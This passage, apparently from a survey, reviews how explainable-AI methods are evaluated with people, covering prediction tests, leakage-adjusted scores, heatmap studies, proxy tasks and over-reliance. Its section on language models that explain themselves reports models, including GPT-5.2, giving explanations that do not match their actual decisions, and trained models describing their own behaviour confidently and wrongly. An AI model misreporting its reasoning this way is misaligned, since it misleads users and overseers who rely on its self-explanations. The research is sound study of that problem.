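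Doshi-Velez and Kim classify word intrusion as a form of prediction test. In their reading, people look for the difference between the model's true output and a corrupted version, and finding it shows that they understand the true output. This fits the scoring, which treats the planted word as the right answer because the model gives it a low probability in that topic, even if people think it belongs there.

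The reading fits less well with what participants do. Someone who has never heard of topic models can pick *apple* out of a list of animals from knowledge of English alone. A topic also scores lower when its words surprise people. In the topic *committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis*, the displayed words accurately showed what the model had learned, and a person who knew the model well would have kept *taxis*. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a human-grounded test to depend on the quality of the explanation, not on whether the model's prediction was correct. Word intrusion cannot separate the two, because the top words are both the model's output and the explanation of it.

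Word intrusion is therefore better understood as testing whether a model groups words as people already do. Topic intrusion is closer to a prediction test, because people are given an input, the document, and use each topic's top words to predict which topic the model assigns a low probability. Researchers could turn word intrusion into a prediction test by showing people a topic's top ten words and asking which of two further words the model ranks higher. People could then do well even on a strange topic if they worked out what was strange about it.

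### One word for several properties

A year before Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had questioned whether interpretability was a single thing that anyone could test. Lipton found that researchers used the word for at least four properties:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning.
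- **Algorithmic transparency:** researchers understand how the training procedure behaves, for example because they can prove that it always reaches the same solution.
- **Post-hoc interpretability:** the model comes with useful information about its predictions, such as similar cases, which may not reveal how it works. Lipton puts the top words of a topic in this group.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Nobody could work through a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs by hand, although each weight may look meaningful. A deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Even a single weight can be misleading, since, as Lipton notes, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age and weak immunity.

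This is a good reason to distrust any general score for interpretability, but a weak reason to avoid testing people. A researcher who claims simulatability can give participants the parameters and time their calculations, while one who claims algorithmic transparency needs a proof and no participants. Lipton advises researchers to say which property they mean and, for post-hoc explanations, to state an objective and show that the explanation meets it. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim. Following Lipton's advice takes more studies, since a result for one property may not hold for another.

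### Explanations that persuade

Tests on people may also favour the wrong explanations. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the reader. Persuasion in this sense can be harmless, such as cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that someone can read it.

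People tend to trust and understand models that match their expectations, so when those expectations are mistaken, an explanation that matches them may score higher than a more accurate one. As researchers publish the high-scoring methods and others imitate them, they could end up telling people what they already believe without intending to. Herman argues this but did not test it experimentally.

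One of Herman's remedies is to build explanations in two steps. Researchers would first produce the most accurate explanation they could and check it with formal measures, and only then simplify or adapt it for readers, so that anyone could see how much accuracy the second step had cost. The other remedy is to write the reader's expectations into the formula that the explanation method minimises, as an extra term:

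C Σᵢ (y_user(xᵢ) − ŷ_expl(xᵢ))²

Here y_user(xᵢ) is the prediction the user expects for case i, ŷ_expl(xᵢ) is the prediction the explanation implies, and C, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. The term pulls the explanation towards the user's view by an amount that researchers can see and control. But they would have to know what the user expects, and Herman concedes that collecting this knowledge is expensive and never complete.

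How serious the problem is depends on the task. A forced choice offers no protection, because people can pick the explanation they already agree with. A prediction test protects against the problem only if researchers include cases where people's false beliefs and the model disagree, since an explanation that confirms such a belief will then lead people to wrong answers.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

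Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, object that human judgment is the wrong tool for one of the most important questions about an explanation, which is whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning or merely plausible to people. Researchers often don't say which of the two they are testing. The worst case, in their view, may be a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that does not describe how the model reached the forecast.

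An explanation can convince people without giving the model's actual reason, as an invented case shows. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from one district and approves everyone else, but the bank explains that the model refuses people with high debts. Of 200 applicants, 100 live in the district, and 80 of them have high debts. Only 10 of the other 100 do. The bank's explanation matches the model's decision for 80 + 90 = 170 applicants, or 85%. Most loan officers would find it convincing, and many would prefer it to "refused because of address". But deleting a refused applicant's debts from the file doesn't change the model's decision, while changing the address to one outside the district does.

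Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking the loan officers whether the explanation is faithful would be pointless, because people who understood the model would not need an explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with reasons written by people. A faithful explanation of a bad decision should look bad, as it did when LIME showed that a classifier recognised messages about atheism by the word *Posting*. People asked to rate that explanation might have given it a low score because of a fault in the classifier.

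They do not accept better task performance as evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, reject those predictions and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

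Those highlights would still be useful. *The XAI alignment problem* (2023) argues that explanations should be more plausible when the model's decision is better, and the imaginary system does very well by that standard. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary for someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. But faithfulness is essential for an auditor who wants to know whether the bank discriminates by address.

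Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies mainly to people's opinions of explanations and to their success at other tasks. They themselves mention forward simulation as a way to check how well an explanation reproduces a model's decisions. In the loan example, participants who trusted the bank's explanation would predict 85% of decisions correctly but would be wrong about all 30 applicants whose debts and address point to different decisions. If asked what would reverse a refusal, they would suggest paying off the debts, and running the model with that change would show that they were wrong.

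A prediction test can therefore expose an unfaithful explanation if it includes the right cases, but a high score does not prove that an explanation is faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. A low score is ambiguous too, because people may have failed to understand a faithful explanation. Researchers have to check faithfulness by changing the input or the model and seeing what happens, as with the debts and the address, but they still need people to check whether anyone understands the explanation.

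Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation simplifies the model, so critics can always find some input on which it fails. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful.

### How often researchers test on people

The lowest published estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term, such as "interpretable machine learning". They kept the 253 whose titles or abstracts also contained *human* or *user* just before a word such as *experiment*, *evaluation*, *feedback* or *interview*.

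Three people scored each of these papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest had a human evaluation and 109 did not. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%.

That figure is a minimum, and the paper's title claims more than the method can support. Suh and colleagues did not search for *study*, so they missed any paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", a very common name for this kind of research. They also missed papers that described their experiments only in the main text. They counted all of these as having no human evaluation, without reading them. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 belonged to the larger collection, the share would be at least 3.3%. Suh and colleagues accept that their search may be imprecise, but point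 out that even a tenfold increase would bring the figure to only 7%.

The share of papers with user studies is higher in audits of major conferences. Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve AI and machine-learning conferences between 2014 and 2020, and reviewed 312 that introduced an explanation method. About one in five included a user study, and one in three supported its method only with examples that looked convincing.

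Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 11% of the papers included a user study and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). If the model were wrong 12% of the time about user studies, the 11% figure would be unreliable, but that question is probably easier to answer than most of the others. The share is lower than in Nauta and colleagues' review, but this does not show that user studies have become rarer, because the two teams covered different conferences and selected papers differently. Moshkovitz and colleagues also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

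Many of the existing human studies are weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. In many, researchers simply asked participants whether a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Many also used college students in place of the pilots, doctors or security experts the explanations were meant for. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the studies they analysed lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look real but contain no useful information about the model. Without a placebo, researchers cannot tell whether participants benefited from an explanation's content or only from having one.

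Practitioners seem to test explanations on people about as rarely. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and only four had run a user study. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

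## Asking people to predict the model

A prediction test, in which people predict a model's output, typically has two phases. In the learning phase, participants see some inputs with the model's outputs, such as film reviews that a model has classified as positive or negative. One group also sees an explanation of each output, while a control group does not. In the test phase, everyone predicts the model's outputs for inputs they haven't seen. People can learn a good deal from examples alone, so researchers subtract the control group's accuracy from that of the group that saw explanations. Other studies test the same people twice, first without explanations and then with them.

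### From accuracy to a gain

Suppose 20 people predict ten outputs each and get 120 of the 200 right, or 60%. They then study explanations, predict the same outputs again and get 136 right, or 68%, a gain of 8 percentage points. The precision of this estimate depends on how many answers changed. If 30 answers went from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, the standard error is √(30 + 14 − 16²/200)/200 = 0.033, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 14.4 points.

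If the two scores came from separate groups of 20 people, the standard error would be √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.68 × 0.32/200) = 0.048. The interval would then run from −1.4 to 17.4 points, so the explanations might have had no effect.

Testing the same people twice is therefore more precise, but they may improve just from practice. If people who repeated the test without explanations went from 60% to 65%, the explanations would account for only 3 of the 8 points. Both calculations also treat the 200 answers as independent, but some people are better at the task and some questions are easier, so the real intervals are often wider.

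A gain means that people learned something from the explanations about how the model behaves on inputs like those in the test. Baer and colleagues call the ability to predict a model's decisions a minimal requirement for explanations. In their task, prior knowledge and visual intuition were no help, so anyone who beat chance had to have learned something about the model. A gain does not show that people would notice the model's mistakes or make better decisions with its help. The absence of a gain is harder to interpret, because the explanations may be useless, people may have predicted well without them, or the test questions may have had little to do with what was explained.

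### Explanations that give away the answer

Some explanations include the model's output. A LIME explanation, for example, can show a predicted probability for each class, so someone who reads "92% positive" can predict the output without understanding anything about the model.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem in two ways. In their forward test, they explained the model's outputs for one set of inputs and tested people on another. In their counterfactual test, they explained the output for one input and asked about an altered version of it. People could still have copied the original output, so they chose alterations that each had a 50% chance of leaving the output unchanged.

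Hase and Bansal also had to stop people from answering the question themselves. Their models were right 81% and 83% of the time, so a participant who ignored the model and gave the correct answer would usually have predicted its output. They therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs and told participants this.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, corrected for leaks after the test instead. They studied written explanations of answers to common-sense questions and of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. A language model, T5, made the predictions in place of a person. An explanation counted as leaking if T5 could predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. The score is

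LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations).

For a single case, the gain is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 850 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while the other 150 lower it by 20. The ordinary gain is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5 points, but the LAS, which weights the two groups equally, is (10 − 20)/2 = −5 points.

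The correction can make a large difference. With one method's explanations for the sentence task, T5 predicted 94% of the outputs, but the LAS was −15.8. The score can also depend on very few cases. About 97% of the human-written explanations for the sentence task leaked, so half of their LAS came from the remaining 3%.

Three of the researchers made predictions for 600 cases to check T5's results. Their judgments of which explanations leaked correlated with T5's at 0.53, but the gains for single cases correlated at only 0.29. Crowd workers also rated explanations from 1 to 5, but their ratings had no clear relation to the gains. They rated leaking explanations slightly higher, by 0.21 points for the common-sense questions and 0.27 for the sentences after adjustment for T5's other predictions. Ratings may therefore partly reflect how plainly an explanation states the answer.

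### Five methods compared

Hase and Bansal used their two tests to compare five kinds of explanation:

- **LIME** lists the five words or features that matter most, with their weights.
- **Anchor** gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always produces the same output.
- **Decision boundary** shows a series of small edits that would change the output.
- **Prototype** shows the most similar typical example and the features that make it similar. Unlike the others, this method is a model in its own right and explains its own outputs.
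- **Composite** combines all four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a model would classify a film review as positive or negative. Others predicted whether a model would classify a person's income as above $50,000, based on a table of facts about the person. Each participant worked with one kind of explanation at a time and made predictions before and after seeing explanations, giving 2,166 responses in all.

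Before they saw explanations, participants averaged 63% on the reviews and 71% on the income data. The table shows the change afterward, in percentage points. The first two columns combine the forward and counterfactual tests, and the last two combine the reviews and income data.

| Method | Reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
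| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME's gain on the income data (95% interval 2.4 to 20.1 points) and Prototype's gain on the counterfactual test (1.0 to 18.1 points). Neither result is secure, because about one of 20 comparisons would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold even if none of the methods had any effect. The other intervals are also wide, roughly 8 to 13 points either side of the estimate, so the study may have been too small to detect some useful effects.

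One test item shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that the review contained *bittersweet*. The altered review replaced *bittersweet* with *teary* and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied, so it didn't help participants predict the new output, which was negative. Across all the methods, after seeing explanations, participants got only 7 of 13 predictions right for this item.

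Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations were among the best rated. On the income data, they averaged 5.1 but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal point out that they have not ruled out a relationship, but if there is none, people's ratings of an explanation will not show whether it helps.

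### Where heatmaps help

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised Hase and Bansal's design because everyone first took the test without explanations, so practice could have affected the results. They instead put people into separate groups, including one that saw placebo explanations.

The study tested attribution maps, which are heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. The 1,150 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, completed three sessions. In each session, they studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images, without heatmaps. They could look back at the earlier examples, so the test did not depend on memory.

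Colin and colleagues measure usefulness as a ratio:

Utility-K = (accuracy of people who saw explanations for K examples) / (accuracy of people who saw the same K examples without explanations).

They combine the ratios from the three sessions into a single score, roughly their average. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

The first of three tasks used a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used a model that sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the model had misclassified. The placebo was a map, computed without the model, of the areas that stand out to the eye.

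| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from a late layer of the network, was the most helpful method for the huskies and wolves. In the first session, people who had seen its maps predicted 78% of the outputs, compared with 56% for people who had seen only the images and outputs. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. For the leaves, only Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, and their gains were smaller. No method helped with the foxes.

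Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed there because they show where in an image a model responds, but not what it responds to. Someone who sees snow highlighted behind a wolf can guess the rule. A highlighted ear doesn't reveal whether the model is responding to its length, shape or colour, which matters when both animals have similar ears. The researchers found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. But the contrast between success and failure is based on three tasks, which also differed in other ways. For example, the fox task was the only one chosen to study the model's mistakes.

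### Learning from the model's behaviour

The control group's accuracy also rose, from 56% to 63% over the three sessions with huskies and wolves, and from 70% to 79% with the leaves. An earlier study had found much larger gains from examples, and none from explanations.

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), 280 Mechanical Turk workers tried to predict a model that answers questions about photographs. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 images. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. On the first 50 images, some workers learned after each prediction whether the model had been right or what it had answered. Nobody received this feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

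Without feedback, workers correctly predicted whether the model would succeed 63% of the time, barely above the 58% from always predicting success. Feedback raised this accuracy by 13 points, and raised accuracy at predicting the model's exact answer from 21% to 51%. Knowing only the model's most common answer to each question would have given 31%, so workers had learned more than those answers. For example, the model tended to answer questions about an object's colour with the main colour of the scene, even if the object wasn't there.

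The explanations were a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), a map of the image regions and words it gave most weight to, and a Grad-CAM heatmap. None of them made a significant difference, whether workers saw them with feedback, without feedback or only during training. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

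Fifty examples of the same question are an unusually good way to learn how a model behaves. Examples might help less if every input were a different question. Even so, the study shows why a control group should see the model's outputs as well as the inputs. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to an explanation what people learned from the outputs.

### Human results and automatic scores

As with topic models, researchers usually evaluate explanations with automatic scores. Colin and colleagues compared their results with one of the most common scores, Deletion. Deletion removes the pixels a heatmap marks as most important, a few at a time, and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. A fast fall suggests the heatmap is faithful.

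Heatmaps with better Deletion scores were not more useful to people. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods for the huskies and the leaves were among the best by Deletion. Each task had only six methods, so the negative trend could be due to chance. A very faithful heatmap may also be too detailed for people to learn from. Colin and colleagues tested this idea by measuring a heatmap's complexity by its compressed file size. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but results for the leaves were inconclusive.

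Other automatic scores compare a heatmap with a box a person drew around the object in the image. In the Pointing Game, a heatmap passes if its brightest point is inside the box. Intersection over union divides the area that the heatmap and the box share by the total area they cover. Weakly supervised localisation counts a heatmap as correct if a box around its highlighted region overlaps enough with the person's box. All three scores assume that a good explanation highlights the object, but a faithful explanation may not, as the classifier that recognised wolves by snow shows.

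Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, compared these scores with the answers of 320 crowd workers. The workers saw an image, the model's label and its confidence, usually with a heatmap or similar images, and decided whether the label was right. People can often judge a label by looking at the image, so this task only partly tests whether they can predict the model. For Grad-CAM heatmaps of everyday objects and animals, the automatic scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.15 to 0.22. For Grad-CAM heatmaps of dog breeds, and for a second method on both sets of images, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

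These correlations give no reason to trust the automatic scores as a guide to usefulness, but they are only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Nguyen and colleagues calculated them only for images that the model had labelled correctly, so "accuracy" means the share of people who accepted the label. A heatmap that made people accept every label would have scored perfectly. The study also guaranteed only two viewers for each combination of image and explanation, so human accuracy for a single image may be very imprecise, which would push any correlation towards zero.

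### Explaining what an agent will do next

More recent studies test explanations written by language models. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains the moves of software agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. An engineer agent that walks east may be heading for rubble to clear or for an unsearched room, and an observer who knows which can predict its next move.

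The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate the agent. For each move, they gave a language model the branch of the tree that led to it and asked for an explanation in plain English. They compared these explanations with the branch written out as text, with explanations based on a list of the agent's past moves, and with explanations by a human expert. The 29 participants predicted the agent's next move, read one of the four explanations and predicted again.

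The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the new explanations as with none. If people were right half the time without an explanation, they would be right 80% of the time with the new ones. The odds were 14 times as high as with explanations based on past moves, and 18 times as high as with the written-out branch. These ratios suggest that people did worse with either of those two than with no explanation. In a separate check of 20 ambiguous moves by an agent that was searching rooms, explanations based on past moves never identified its strategy, because the language model assumed the agent was trying to rescue people.

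Participants' preferences again didn't match their gains in prediction accuracy. They predicted far better with the new explanations than with those based on past moves, but liked the two about equally. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation based on past moves didn't fit the agent's strategy, but accepted it because it might have fitted a different agent. Participants also preferred the expert's explanations to the new ones, although the two led to similar accuracy.

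Zhang and colleagues' data are too imprecise to establish their other conclusion, that people cannot reliably detect false statements in explanations. The odds that a participant reported a false statement were 1.6 times as high when the explanation contained one, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 10.

### Language models that explain themselves

People can also ask a language model to explain its answers. If it answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such expectations are correct. Crowd workers read a model's answer and explanation, then inferred, where they could, how the model would answer related questions. The score, called precision, is the share of these inferences that match the model's actual answers.

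In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. Readers would then expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it is not. For yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. The study had no control group without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to the 80%.

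*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added this comparison. Its 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Confidence rose more clearly than accuracy, from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance, so the abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve" people's accuracy is too strong.

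Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and these gained far more from explanations than people did, about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which let the language models decline to guess but required people to answer. Without explanations, the weaker model's accuracy was only 40.5% on one type of question, worse than coin-flipping, which suggests that declining counted as a mistake. If so, an explanation could raise the score just by prompting more guesses.

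This matters for the largest study of self-explanations, which used only language models as predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted the judgment for a similar case that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

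NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

By this formula, the gain from 60% to 68% in the earlier example is 8/40, or 20%, while a gain from 90% to 98% is 8/10, or 80%. The ratio that Colin and colleagues use is 1.13 for the first gain and 1.09 for the second, so the two formulas can rank the same results in opposite orders.

Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points. Much of this improvement did not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the NSG fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. It fell consistently across all five model families, which suggests that models do have some information about themselves that other models lack.

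Some explanations were misleading. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve.

Chance also limits how predictable a language model can be. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same question, which complicates any test of its explanations. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect for two models. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78% for one and 91% for the other. The actual figures were both about 35%, so randomness explains only a minority of the errors.

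The positive result may not extend beyond simple judgments about structured cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, again with language models as predictors. Explanations from two models did not improve predictions. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the trained models gave confident, detailed and often wrong descriptions of what would change their behaviour.

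## Whether simplified tasks forecast real decisions

People who use a model at work usually have to make their own decision, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy, rather than predict the model's output. They can follow the model's advice or ignore it. Researchers who run a prediction test, or ask people which explanation they trust, often assume that the results carry over to such decisions. Several experiments have tested this assumption, with discouraging results.

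### The same explanations in two tasks

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) made the most direct comparison. It used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was wrong about six plates.

The AI's explanations either showed four other plates that it considered similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. In one case, the similar plates revealed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the list included avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

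In the prediction task, 183 people learned each plate's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, a different group judged the fat content themselves while they could see the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them also saw explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
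| **Prediction task** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Share who trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share who trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

People trusted and preferred one kind of explanation in the simplified task and the other kind in the decision task. They predicted the AI's decisions equally accurately with both kinds, so their accuracy did not indicate that showing similar plates would help people catch more of the AI's mistakes. In the decision task, people preferred the kind of explanation that left them worse at catching mistakes.

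Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. A prediction task forces people to study the explanation, but someone making a decision can skip it and take the advice. People in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people in the decision task may have skipped them more often. In a follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely.

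The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. But with only two kinds of explanation, a simplified test could point to the better one by chance. Participants in the prediction task did prefer the similar plates, which worked better when the AI was wrong. The practical difference was also small. Over all 24 plates, the percentages in the table work out to about 74% correct decisions with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists, while always agreeing with the AI would have given 75%.

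### A model that people could predict but not correct

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested separately whether people could predict a model's output, whether they followed its predictions and whether they noticed its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

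The researchers varied only how they presented the model, which used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw the dollar amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the features and the resulting price. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's answers had to come from the presentation.

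In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw twelve apartments. Those with a model guessed what price it would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see the amounts in the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, so this presentation would rank first on a prediction test. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its amounts. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the people using it.

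The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model does not account for whether an apartment has enough bedrooms to justify its bathrooms, so it priced this one $700,000 above an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the amounts were well placed to notice the problem, but their estimates were closer to the inflated price than the estimates of people who could not see them.

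A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same results. In the third, people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and revised their estimates after seeing its prices. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far advice moves someone:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|.

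Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a model price of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway toward the model, which gives a weight of 0.5. Unlike the distance between the final estimate and the model's price, this weight distinguishes people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the model. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Seeing the amounts also no longer made people worse at correcting the model's prices for the unusual apartments.

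Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned some people when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw the numbers. The warning largely eliminated this difference.

In the first two experiments, the prediction test may have made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, since those who had just correctly guessed its inflated price may have stayed close to that number. The test can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing. Still, researchers who want to measure how well people predict a model and how well they catch its mistakes have reason to be wary of testing both on the same item. The evidence about mistakes also comes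 from one simple model and a few unusual apartments, most of which the researchers invented.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a reason why people can predict a model without being able to correct it. An explanation computed from a model can show how the model decides, but people also need knowledge of the task to recognise a mistake. For example, people who know how much a model adds to an apartment's price for each bathroom can predict how much it will add for a third. To tell that the resulting price is too high for a one-bedroom apartment, they also need to know that a third bathroom adds little value there. Good results on a prediction test should therefore carry over to decisions only when users have such knowledge and remember to apply it.

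### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. The table shows an invented case in which people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 84 times, first without explanations and then with them.

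| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right (84 cases)** | Correct decision: 76 without explanations, 80 with | Under-reliance: 8 without, 4 with |
| **AI is wrong (16 cases)** | Over-reliance: 6 without, 10 with | Correct decision: 10 without, 6 with |

People make 86 correct decisions with or without explanations, so their overall accuracy does not show that over-reliance rose from 6 cases to 10. The explanations made them accept more advice, and whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right. If people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the table, but the AI were right 95 times in 100, explanations would raise accuracy from about 89% to 92%. If the AI were right only 60 times in 100, they would lower it from about 79% to 72%. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make explanations look helpful even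 if they only make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

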